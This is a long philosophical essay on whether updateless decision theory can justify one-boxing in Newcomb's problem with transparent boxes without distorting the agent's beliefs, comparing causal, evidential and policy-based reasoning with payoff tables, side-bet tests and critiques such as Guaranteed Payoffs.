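# One-boxing with transparent boxes: can updateless decision theories do it without distorting belief?

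## The transparent-box problem and what distorted belief would be

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969, in an essay that, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), introduced philosophers to it. An agent stands before two boxes. The small box is transparent and holds $1,000. The large box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the large box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Then it went away. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time, and dollars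 stand for whatever the agent values, so each extra thousand is worth as much as the last.

Two theories of choice give opposite answers. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it knows. One-boxing indicates a 99% chance that the large box is full, so its expected value is $990,000. Two-boxing indicates a 1% chance, so its expected value is $11,000, including the sure $1,000. An agent following EDT therefore takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The predictor has already left, so the choice cannot affect the contents. If the agent thinks the large box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes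 both boxes.

Lewis (1981) took his title, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, from the one-boxers' taunt. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that he never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to be had when he chose. On this view, the predictor had set the riches aside for irrational people, so their wealth doesn't show how one should choose. Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff, with each side free to keep its own conception of rationality.

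Some people doubt that the puzzle deserves this much attention. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) ends with a challenge to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities the puzzle needs. That's a fair demand, and stipulating 99% doesn't meet it, but the stipulation is enough to compare what different theories recommend.

### When the agent can see into both boxes

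In the transparent-box problem, the large box is transparent too. The idea goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In their variant, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box first, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes this variant from a 1981 printing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). As they state it, the predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the small box behind on seeing that both boxes are full.

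Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. CDT recommends two-boxing, as it does when the box is opaque, because the contents are fixed and taking both boxes adds $1,000. EDT now recommends two-boxing too. By a test in Lewis's paper, EDT favors one-boxing only if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001 compared with two-boxing ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). With an opaque box, the probability is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the difference is well above the threshold. With a transparent box, the agent already sees the million, so the probability is 1, or very close to it, whichever act it performs. The difference is zero, and the evidential theorist takes both boxes.

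The predictor can foresee all this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find the large box empty. Greene concludes that the taunt now applies to causal and evidential theorists alike. This is a little surprising, because Lewis proved that no predictor could arrange to reward the choice that is irrational by evidential standards, unless by surprise. But his proof applies only to an agent who still treats its own choice as strong evidence of what the predictor did, and looking into the box destroys that evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box is full.

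An agent who can already see the million seems to gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. Greene traces the disagreement over whether to leave it to two different experiments. If we vary the act and hold the contents fixed, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond to it, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get a million and the others tend to get a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares favor the second experiment. They add that CDT and EDT agents, given advance notice of the transparent problem, would both bind themselves to one-box if they could, and they ask why an agent should need to bind itself.

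Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the transparent-box problem to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert, and will take it to the city only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, yet many people feel that it should. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have exactly the same structure, and they do. But the intuition is less useful than it looks because, as they allow, the hitchhiker owes something to the person who saved its life, and the transparent-box problem involves no such debt.

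On the other side, Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who one-box here "insane". A character in the philosophical dialogue *Riches and Rationality* objects more calmly that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Someone who sees an empty box and someone who sees a million have different evidence, so they face different choices, and the second person's wealth does not show that the first chose badly. That seems right about the two acts, but it doesn't explain why the first person saw an empty box. In 99 cases out of 100, the reason is that the predictor foresaw what that person would do with a full one.

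### What the predictor asks

With an opaque box the predictor has one thing to forecast. With transparent boxes it has two, because an agent might do one thing on seeing a full box and another on seeing an empty one. A rule that says what to do for each thing the agent might observe is a *policy*, and there are four of them here. The predictor may base its decision on any of these rules:

- **Full-box rule:** fill the large box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full.
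- **Empty-box rule:** fill it if the agent would one-box on seeing it empty.
- **Either-way rule:** fill it only if the agent would one-box in both situations.

For a predictor that makes no mistakes, the agent walks away with these sums:

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Either-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
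| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

So whether the agent should one-box when it can see the money depends on the rule. Under the full-box rule, an agent gets the million if it would leave the small box when it sees that the large one is full. Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full. But the agent gets the million only if it would leave the $1,000 when it sees that the large box is empty, which is a much stranger thing to be willing to do. Under the either-way rule, the agent must be willing to leave the small box whether the large one is full or empty.

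A simpler rule is that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent will in fact one-box, but the predictor cannot follow this rule with some agents. An agent with the policy in the last row takes both boxes if the predictor fills the box and one if the predictor leaves it empty, so the predictor breaks the rule either way. The full-box rule is the usual choice in the literature and appears both in Yudkowsky and Soares and in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023).

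### Choosing before and after looking

The last paper mentioned introduces the transparent-box problem as relevant to how an agent should update its beliefs from its observations. An everyday example shows what updating is and why it normally causes no trouble.

Someone about to leave home thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. This is her *prior*, her probability before she takes an observation into account. She looks out of the window and sees dark clouds, which she knows appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones. Out of 100 mornings, 20 are rainy, and 16 of those have dark clouds. The other 80 are dry, and 8 of those have dark clouds. So 16 of the 24 mornings with dark clouds are rainy, and her probability of rain is now two in three. This is her *posterior*, and moving from the prior to the posterior is called *updating*.

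She could decide whether to take the umbrella when she looks out the window, using her posterior. Or she could use her prior to settle on a policy the night before, taking the umbrella only if the clouds are dark. If she reasons correctly, she does the same thing either way, because her policy doesn't affect which clouds appear, so she can work out the best response to each kind of sky separately.

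With transparent boxes, that last condition fails. What the agent sees depends on the policy the predictor expects it to follow, and a policy that looks wasteful when the box is full may be the reason the box is full. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for what it actually observes. Under the full-box rule, this means one-boxing even when the agent can see the million.

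### Distorted belief, and a bet to detect it

An updateless agent that one-boxes after seeing the million may seem to be fooling itself, since it chooses as if the box's contents were still undecided. Some proposed solutions do tamper with what the agent knows. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a post by a proponent of one such approach, explains that the approach required the agent to forget having seen that the box was full. The author had always found this part shaky, and came to think it was not the best way to frame the problem.

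*Epistemic distortion* means holding a credence (a degree of belief) about the boxes that the evidence does not support, because of the choice it leads to. The second half of the definition matters. An agent may have honest grounds for doubting what it sees, and then a lower credence is no distortion. This is one reason for using a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If the predictor could never be wrong, an agent who saw a full box and was about to take both would be looking at something impossible, and it would have real evidence that its eyes deceived it. With a 1% error rate, it can conclude that the predictor slipped. (A predictor that works by running simulations of the agent raises another honest doubt, about whether the agent is the real chooser at all.)

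Here are three things that an agent looking at a full box might do, and only the first has to involve distortion:

- *It might believe that the box is empty*, or lower its credence that the box is full. If nothing in the evidence calls for this and the agent does it in order to end up one-boxing, the belief is distorted.
- *It might suppose, for the sake of argument, that the box is empty.* An engineer who asks what would happen if a sound bridge lost a cable has not come to doubt the cable. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about the hypothetical scenarios in which an agent pictures the results of its options. They describe these as instruments that the agent builds out of its beliefs, comparable to notes on scratch paper, and deny that they are beliefs themselves.
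- *It might give weight to a case that it knows did not happen.* Two friends toss a coin for who pays for dinner. The loser may pay up partly because of how the arrangement would have treated her had the coin landed the other way, and she can do this without the slightest doubt about how it landed.

One could object to the second and third as ways of deciding what to do, since it may be foolish to lose real money because of a merely supposed box or a coin toss that went the other way. But that is an objection to how the agent gets from its beliefs to its choice, and it needs its own argument, separate from the charge that the beliefs are false.

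A *side bet* can distinguish the three cases, which look the same from the outside because the agent leaves the $1,000 behind in each. Suppose that after the agent has looked into the boxes, a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $100 if the large box is full. The predictor ignores the bet, and the payout doesn't depend on whether the agent takes one box or two. An agent that is practically certain of the million should be glad to buy the ticket at $99. An agent that has talked itself down to a credence of one half will refuse to pay more than $50, and one that has come to believe the box is empty will pay almost nothing.

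The test is also fair to an agent that judges whole policies by its prior. The predictor ignores the ticket, so a policy about tickets has no effect on what the agent sees. Buying at $99 whenever the large box is visibly full makes a dollar each time and costs nothing otherwise, so choosing by the prior and choosing by the posterior lead to the same bet. The side bet cannot distinguish supposing from giving weight, because both kinds of agent will buy the ticket, so telling them apart requires looking at their reasoning.

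So we should ask, for each version of the problem and each proposed solution, whether an agent can one-box and still bet on the contents of the large box as the evidence warrants.

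## A full box: choosing a policy while believing what one sees

Under the full-box rule, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million and takes only the large box gives up $1,000 it can also see. UDT recommends doing so, based on a short calculation that doesn't require the agent to doubt that the box is full.

### How updateless decision theory began

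The theory started as a post on the online forum LessWrong. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) there on August 13, and the name "updateless" came later. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives an input containing everything the AI remembers and senses, and must return an output, which is the AI's decision. Dai then asks what follows if S returns one output for that input rather than another.

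Dai treats the universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine, possibly in several places. Every call to S with the same input returns the same output. Other code, such as an accurate forecast of S, may also have to match S's output without containing S. S should return whichever output leads to the best run of the whole program.

In the transparent-box problem, the predictor works out what S would return for the input "the large box is full", and fills the box if the answer is "take one box". S then receives the actual contents as its input and returns a choice. Its answer to "full" therefore affects both the forecast and, if the box is full, the choice itself. Answering "take one box" loses $1,000 in the choice but very probably gains a million through the forecast.

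On seeing the million, an agent that updates would set the probability of every empty-box world to zero and rescale the rest. Dai's algorithm doesn't do this. S can leave a world out of the calculation if its answer to the current input makes no difference there, which usually has the same effect as ruling that world out. But S's answer to "full" does make a difference to worlds where the box is empty, because the predictor used a forecast of that answer there too. S therefore keeps those worlds in the calculation even when it sees the million.

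In February 2010 Dai found a flaw in the original algorithm. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they match. The algorithm looks for the best output for the input it has received, but copy 1 can't tell how its choice relates to copy 2's. If it assumes that the copies always match, it expects nothing from either letter. If it assumes that they always differ, it expects $10 from either letter, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

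Dai's fix was to have the algorithm choose the best policy, a complete table that assigns an output to each possible input, before taking its own input into account. The algorithm then looks up the output for the input it received. Both copies choose the same table, say A for 1 and B for 2, and collect their money. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally sets out the original and revised versions, which Dai calls UDT1 and UDT1.1.

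Under the full-box rule the repair changes nothing, because one-boxing on a full box is the better entry whatever the agent would do with an empty one. The repair matters under the either-way rule, which requires one-boxing in both situations. An agent that expects to two-box in one situation gains nothing by one-boxing in the other. If it reviews one entry at a time, it may keep two-boxing in both and never find the policy that pays a million.

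### What each policy is worth

McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 gives the value of a policy as a sum over everything that might happen. In more familiar letters it is:

EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) × U(w)

Here π is a policy, and *w* ranges over possible worlds, or complete courses of events. P(*w* | π) is the prior probability of a world given that the agent has that policy, and U(*w*) is how good that world is for the agent. Dai did not explain how an algorithm should arrive at such probabilities in general, but assigned the task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and listed the problem as open. In the transparent-box problem, the probabilities come from the stipulated 99%. Where a prior comes from when nobody stipulates one is a harder question, which Meacham tries to answer with a theory of initial credences.

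| Policy | Large box full | Large box empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 99% × $1,000,000 | 1% × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box whatever it sees | 99% × $1,000,000 | 1% × $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | 1% × $1,001,000 | 99% × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 1% × $1,001,000 | 99% × $0 | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, the agent takes the $1,000 when the predictor errs and leaves the box empty. This is worth only $10 on average, but it costs nothing, since under this rule the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent would do with an empty box.

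The ranking holds even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose it is right with probability *q*, whichever way the agent is disposed. The first policy then beats constant two-boxing by $1,999,000 × *q* − $1,000,000, which is positive whenever *q* is above about 50.03%.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that choosing policies rather than acts is not enough to produce this result. The agent must also keep the observation out of the probabilities by which it ranks policies. If it looked at the million, updated, and then ranked policies by its posterior, all the empty-box worlds would drop out of the calculation. Every policy that one-boxes on a full box would be worth $1,000,000, every policy that two-boxes on one would be worth $1,001,000, and the agent would take both boxes. The paper finds that with both changes, a causal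 theorist and an evidential theorist both one-box, so it doesn't matter here whether we read P(*w* | π) as the effect of adopting a policy or as the news that one has it.

### When policies and updating agree

An agent that ranks policies without updating on its observations still uses those observations when it acts, because a policy specifies a response to each thing the agent might see. In ordinary situations, following the best policy means doing exactly what an updating agent would do.

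This holds if two conditions are met. The probability of each observation must be the same whatever the policy. And what happens after an observation must depend only on the act that the policy prescribes for that observation, and not on what it prescribes for others. Write π(*o*) for the act that the policy prescribes on seeing *o*, and V(*a*, *o*) for the expected utility of act *a* by the agent's posterior after seeing *o*. We can then group the worlds by what the agent sees in them:

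EU(π) = Σ P(o) × V(π(o), o), summing over the observations o

Each term contains the act for only one observation, and no policy can change the P(*o*) in front of it. So the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each V separately, which is what an agent does if it looks first, updates, and then chooses.

The woman deciding about her umbrella sees dark clouds on 24 of 100 mornings, and it rains on 16 of those. It also rains on 4 of the other 76. If she counts carrying the umbrella as a cost of $1 and a soaking as a cost of $4, then always carrying it costs her an average of $1.00 a day, never carrying it costs $0.80, carrying it only under dark clouds costs $0.40, and carrying it only under lighter skies costs $1.40. Carrying it on lighter mornings adds 60 cents to her average cost whether or not she carries it on dark ones, so she can settle the two cases separately, in either order.

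The same comparison works for the boxes. One-boxing on an empty box lowers the agent's average payoff by $10 if it one-boxes on a full box (from $990,010 to $990,000), but by $990 if it two-boxes on a full box (from $11,000 to $10,010). The value of one entry depends on the other because the entry for a full box determines how often the agent meets an empty one.

In the formula, P(*o*) has become P(*o* | π), so the first condition fails. The two-boxer is right that V is $1,000 higher for two-boxing once the box is full. But a policy that collects this $1,000 also lowers the probability of seeing a full box from 99% to 1%, and the loss from that is far greater. (The second condition still holds. Another predictor could break it by paying the agent after one observation for what it would have done after a different one.)

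Dai's post includes a case in which an AI that never updates should still act as if it did. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. Under this rule, honest probabilities do best on average. The AI chooses its policy by averaging over every order in which the balls might come out, and it never updates. The best policy still states the proportion of red balls among those left: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian would necessarily give the same probabilities, because a prediction has no influence on which ball comes out and both conditions hold.

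### Betting on what is in plain view

The same reasoning applies to a side bet. Suppose that whenever the agent sees a full box, a bookmaker offers it a $400 ticket that pays $1,000 if the box is full. As before, the predictor ignores the bet. A policy now also includes whether to buy the ticket. The best policy buys it and is worth 99% × $1,000,600 + 1% × $1,000, or $990,604. This is $594 more than the same policy without the ticket, so the updateless agent buys the ticket and then takes only the full box.

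Buying at $400 shows only that the agent's credence is above 40%, but we can raise the price. At any price *c*, the ticket adds 99% × ($1,000 − *c*) to the value of the policy. The prior probability of a full box, here 99%, affects the size of the gain but can't turn it into a loss, so the agent will pay up to $1,000, as someone certain of the contents would. The same is true of the constant two-boxer, whose prior is only 1%, since the $400 ticket still adds $6 to the value of its policy.

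The agent's bets also reflect its uncertainty. Suppose that one in a hundred of the boxes that look full contains fake banknotes, and the ticket pays only for real ones. By the same calculation, the agent should then pay at most $990 for the ticket, because its posterior probability that the notes are real is 99%.

A critic might object that the updateless agent doesn't really believe the million is there. On one common view, a belief is a state that guides what people do, given what they want. The agent may be willing to bet on the million, but it decides about the $1,000 by a calculation that still includes worlds where the million isn't there. Some explanations of UDT lend support to this objection. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a post from 2010, describes the agent as acting as if there were no fact of the matter about which of several situations it is in. The post also says, about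 a related problem with a coin, that updating on how the coin fell "doesn't affect anything". If updating had no effect on anything the agent did, its posterior would hardly count as a belief.

But the remark goes too far if we apply it to the boxes. What the agent sees affects the main choice, because its policy is to leave the $1,000 if the box is full and take it if the box is empty. The agent also acts on its certainty in everything that the predictor ignores. It will order a van for the money, phone the bank, and tell a friend who asks that the box contains a million dollars.

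People also sometimes have good reason to keep a belief out of one decision. A judge may hear a confession that the police got illegally, be quite sure that it is true, and still acquit because the law forbids her to use it. The rule exists partly to influence how the police behave in other cases. Her acquittal doesn't mean that she doubts the confession, and she would still bet on the defendant's guilt.

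A better reply for the critic is that the agent worked out even the ticket purchase from its prior, so it didn't use a posterior there either. That's true of Dai's algorithm, which need not store a posterior at all. If believing consists of being disposed to bet and answer in certain ways, the algorithm still has the right belief about the box. If believing requires a stored estimate, an agent can keep one, and UDT doesn't require it to change the estimate to suit its choice. Neither case involves a false belief or a distorted credence. The critic could still insist that a genuine belief must govern every choice to which it is relevant. But that would make it impossible by definition to one-box while believing the million is there, and it would imply that the judge doesn't believe the confession.

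Refusing a bet is evidence of doubt only when nothing else depends on the refusal, so the side bet tests the agent's belief only if the predictor ignores it. If the predictor instead left the box empty for anyone it expected to buy the ticket, an updateless agent would refuse the ticket even while knowing that the box was full.

### Does the money justify the choice?

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still choose badly, so leaving the $1,000 needs a further defense. Most of the positive case is the wealth argument, which Lewis answered when evidential theorists taunted him with it. With transparent boxes it applies to them too, since an agent following either CDT or EDT can expect $11,000, while an updateless agent can expect $990,010. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds that an agent can get the higher expected payoff even if it never had a chance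 to commit in advance. It only has to notice which commitment it would have wanted and act accordingly, because a predictor that is right 99% of the time will usually have foreseen that it would.

Evidential theorists can try to limit the wealth argument to the opaque box. In *Riches and Rationality*, a character named Erica insists on comparing only people who face the same choice. She one-boxes when the box is opaque and taunts her friend Chloe for being poorer. Chloe reminds her of a game with two transparent cups, in which another contestant, Fred, saw $100 in one cup and left the $10 in the other. Fred did better than Erica, but Erica denies that he chose well, because he had different evidence. Chloe replies that one-boxers with opaque boxes also tend to have more money in front of them. If Fred's better opportunities make his winnings irrelevant, it is hard to see why Erica's better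 opportunities don't make her winnings irrelevant too. Erica's principle is that people with the same evidence face the same choice, but that doesn't follow from the wealth argument.

Greene tries to give the argument a firmer basis by treating a decision theory like a drug in a trial. A pharmacist judges a drug by what happens to the people who take it, and Greene thinks decision theorists should likewise judge theories by their results before looking for axioms. The trial is a thought experiment with strict controls. The agents' credences match the objective chances, and they can think as long as they need, so no theory does badly because its users were misinformed or slow. If agents still differ in wealth when their goals, abilities, beliefs and luck are equal, Greene finds it odd to call the poorer ones more rational, since their rationality would then be a handicap.

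The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that it's easy to rig such comparisons. He imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that isn't evidence for either theory.

Greene's controls exclude this dinner because they don't allow rewards that depend on the theory itself. The predictor in Newcomb's problem passes the test because it responds to predicted one-boxing, whatever reasoning leads to it, and Greene concludes that it isn't rewarding irrationality as such. That answers the dinner example but not Schwarz's general point that wealth matters only among agents who face the same choice. Schwarz applies this point to transparent boxes, and it matches Erica's reply about Fred.

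For opponents of one-boxing, then, the table of policies shows which disposition earns the most but not which act is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, Schwarz accepts that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million but still calls two-boxing the rational choice, because it guarantees $1,000 more. (Critics have generalized this into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option pays should take the one that pays most.) Lewis adopted Gibbard and Harper's moral that such a predictor rewards irrationality, but he suggests "pre-rewarded" as the better word, since the irrational act doesn't bring about the reward. His correction is central to the dispute, since the million is there due to what the agent was like when the predictor examined it, and leaving the $1,000 afterward adds nothing.

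Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2007), also dismisses the wealth objection to CDT. He offers an example in which evidential theorists foreseeably do worse than causal ones, although Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), reply that the example is subtly incoherent. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), argues that the wealth argument cannot settle whether CDT is adequate. That seems right, because Greene's trial shows what happens to agents who use a theory, and a two-boxer can accept every result but deny that theories should be judged that way. Greene, from the opposing side, says much the same, advising those who judge acts by their effects simply to admit that rational agents end up poorer here.

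So the one-boxer needs a further premise that connects the disposition worth having to the act worth performing. Greene discusses several attempts to supply one. David Gauthier proposed that if following a plan maximizes expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should later do what the plan requires. But this leaves open which earlier time counts, and if we evaluate the plans after the predictor has made its forecast, two-boxing again has the higher expected utility. Edward McClennen evaluated the plan at the moment the agent resolved to follow it, which doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor while standing in front of the boxes. UDT ranks policies using a prior that doesn't include the observation, whether or not the agent ever had a chance to resolve on a plan, so it covers the case that McClennen's proposal misses. But a two-boxer will want to know why an agent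 should act on a prior it may never have held.

One answer is to stop presenting this as a theory of rational choice. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of such choices as cooperation with one's past self, and claims that this gives the same recommendations while sounding much less strange. A two-boxer could accept that without changing their view of what maximizes expected utility at the time of choice. The drawback for the one-boxer is that leaving the $1,000 becomes more like keeping a promise, and someone who doesn't care about keeping it has made no mistake in reasoning.

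According to Greene, Gauthier later became more cautious and held that it is rational to follow a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never committed to the plan. One-boxing in front of a full box passes this test, because the agent gets $1,000,000, and without the plan it would almost certainly have found an empty box and left with $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box would fail, because the agent would get nothing.

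## An empty box: leaving $1,000 when the large box holds nothing

Under the full-box rule, no agent has a reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent would do there. Under the either-way rule, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box whether the large box is full or empty. An agent that would take the $1,000 on finding the large box empty will therefore probably find it empty.

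### What the four policies are worth

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about whether an agent would leave the small box in both situations.

| Policy | Large box full | Large box empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | 99% × $1,000,000 | 1% × $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | 1% × $1,001,000 | 99% × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 1% × $1,000,000 | 99% × $1,000 | $10,990 |
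| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 1% × $1,001,000 | 99% × $0 | $10,010 |

One-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one was the best policy under the full-box rule, but here it earns $10 less on average than always two-boxing. On the same comparison, one-boxing only on an empty box earns $990 less, and one-boxing in both cases earns $979,000 more.

Whether constant one-boxing beats constant two-boxing depends on the predictor's accuracy, *q*, and the large prize, *M*. Constant one-boxing is worth *qM* on average. Constant two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*)(*M* + $1,000) + *q* × $1,000, or *M* + $1,000 − *qM*. One-boxing is therefore better when *q* is greater than 1/2 + $500/*M*. This threshold is 50.05% for a prize of $1,000,000 and 55% for a prize of $10,000. With a prize of $1,000 or less, no predictor is accurate enough to make one-boxing better.

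Even the 55% would be hard to check from the predictor's record, because the prediction covers two situations and each agent faces only one. If an agent finds a full box and leaves the $1,000, onlookers don't learn what it would have done with an empty box. If it finds an empty box and leaves the $1,000, they can't tell whether the predictor was wrong or the agent would have taken both boxes had the large one been full. Measuring the accuracy would require putting the same agent through both situations, perhaps by copying a computer program and running it twice. The 99% is therefore more of a stipulation here than it was with an opaque box.

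### The unlucky one in a hundred

Out of 1,000 agents that always leave the small box, about 990 find the large box full and go home with $1 million. The other ten find it empty and know that this is because the predictor misjudged them. The predictor has gone, and nobody will stop them from taking the $1,000 in plain view, but they leave it and go home with nothing.

Leaving the $1,000 looks more like self-deception than anything in the full-box case. A side bet can test whether the agent believes the large box is full. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $1,000 if the large box is full, and the predictor ignores the sale. The prior probability of a full box is 99%, so an agent that bet by its prior would pay up to $990. But if the updateless agent sees an empty box, buying the ticket at any price *c* lowers the value of its policy by 1% × *c*, so it won't buy. It will pay up to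 $1,000 for the opposite ticket, which pays $1,000 if the box is empty. It might buy that ticket for $999, make a $1 profit, and still leave the $1,000 in the small box.

Leaving the $1,000 when the large box is empty is very odd behavior, but only the agent's final choice is odd. Its bets about the box are exactly those a two-boxer would make in the same situation.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks a theory that recommends this kind of choice has failed a basic test. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of UDT. One of the paper's main arguments uses a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which applies when an agent is certain of both the state of the world and the payoff of each option. MacAskill thinks expected utility theory has nothing to add in such cases, and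 the agent should choose the option with the highest payoff.

When the large box is empty, the agent knows that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. By Guaranteed Payoffs, it should take the $1,000. The principle also rules out one-boxing when the large box is full, where the options pay $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, but there the one-boxer can at least cite the $1,000,000 it receives in defense of its choice.

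MacAskill gives two answers to the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. The first is that a person is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence. The second is that he could restate the principle for someone who is nearly certain, and that is enough here. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the large box has a false bottom with the million under it, taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking only the large one.

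MacAskill describes a higher-stakes case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent knows that this means burning to death.

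As with the boxes, the recommendation comes from judging a policy across all the cases. A policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time and kills the agent once in a trillion trillion, so by the prior it is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People take far greater risks of a horrible death for $100, but they do so before they know the outcome, whereas this agent can already see the bomb.

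A reply posted beneath MacAskill's essay points out that the description omits what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so an updateless agent that sees a bomb pays $100 and lives. This version resembles the full-box rule, where only the response to good news affects the prediction. UDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, because then the prediction depends on the response to bad news. The two versions are easy to confuse, but the second is much harder to defend. The either-way rule belongs with the second version, though there an agent that sees bad news gives up only $1,000.

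### Was it only a bad bet?

A defender of the updateless agent can compare it to someone who took a good bet and lost. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, the decision theorist Abram Demski argues that such choices are optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. A 99% chance of $1 million is well worth a 1% chance of going home without the $1,000, and an agent that finds the large box empty is in the unlucky 1% of cases.

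MacAskill doubts that we should judge choices by the prior. Suppose someone expects to like avocado sandwiches best, but tries both and finds that she prefers hummus. Judged by her prior, he says, the avocado sandwich is still the better choice, which is absurd. Demski answers that UDT ranks policies, and that even by the prior, eating whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer is a better policy than always eating avocado. This reply works for the sandwich example because her preference doesn't depend on a prediction of what she will order, so the best policy and updating recommend the same sandwich.

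The comparison with a bet has a weakness, though. A gambler hands over her stake before the wheel stops, so she has nothing left to decide once she loses. The agent at the empty box has not yet paid anything, and must decide after losing whether to give up $1,000 that nobody can force it to hand over. Calling this the price of the bet assumes that the agent has some obligation to pay, which a two-boxer denies.

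Parfit's hitchhiker is supposed to make paying afterward look reasonable. Once the passenger is in the city, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should keep her $1,000. To remove gratitude and promises from the case, suppose the driver is a machine with no feelings whose goal is for her to burn the $1,000 in the street. It shuts itself down for good before she reaches a cash machine. Some people would still burn the money. In the desert, the passenger would have been glad to buy a device that would break her arm if she failed to pay. If that is a sensible purchase, it seems cheaper and safer to be someone who pays without it.

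The argument carries over to a full box, because the passenger in the city already has the large benefit and must decide whether to pay a small amount for it. An empty box is more like being left behind. Imagine a driver who rescues only those who would pour away their last water if they saw her drive off without them. Being such a person is an excellent way to get out of the desert, since she nearly always judges correctly. But if she misjudges such a person and leaves him behind, pouring away his water doesn't have the intuitive support that paying the driver has in the original case.

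Another argument is aimed at people who one-box when the large box is opaque but accept Guaranteed Payoffs. These positions are consistent, since the principle applies only under certainty. But suppose a friend can see into the opaque box. Whatever she sees, Guaranteed Payoffs would require an agent that also knew the contents to take both boxes. The agent can work this out without asking her, yet it one-boxes anyway. If it can reasonably disregard what it would do with full information in that case, the principle seems less fundamental. An evidential theorist can answer that an agent should act on its own evidence, not the friend's. That answer is coherent, but it commits the theorist to paying to avoid seeing into the box.

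### How much of the dispute is verbal

Both sides accept that agents do better if they are disposed, or bind themselves in advance, to leave the small box. Their disagreement may be only about whether to call the act of leaving it "rational" or "an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having".

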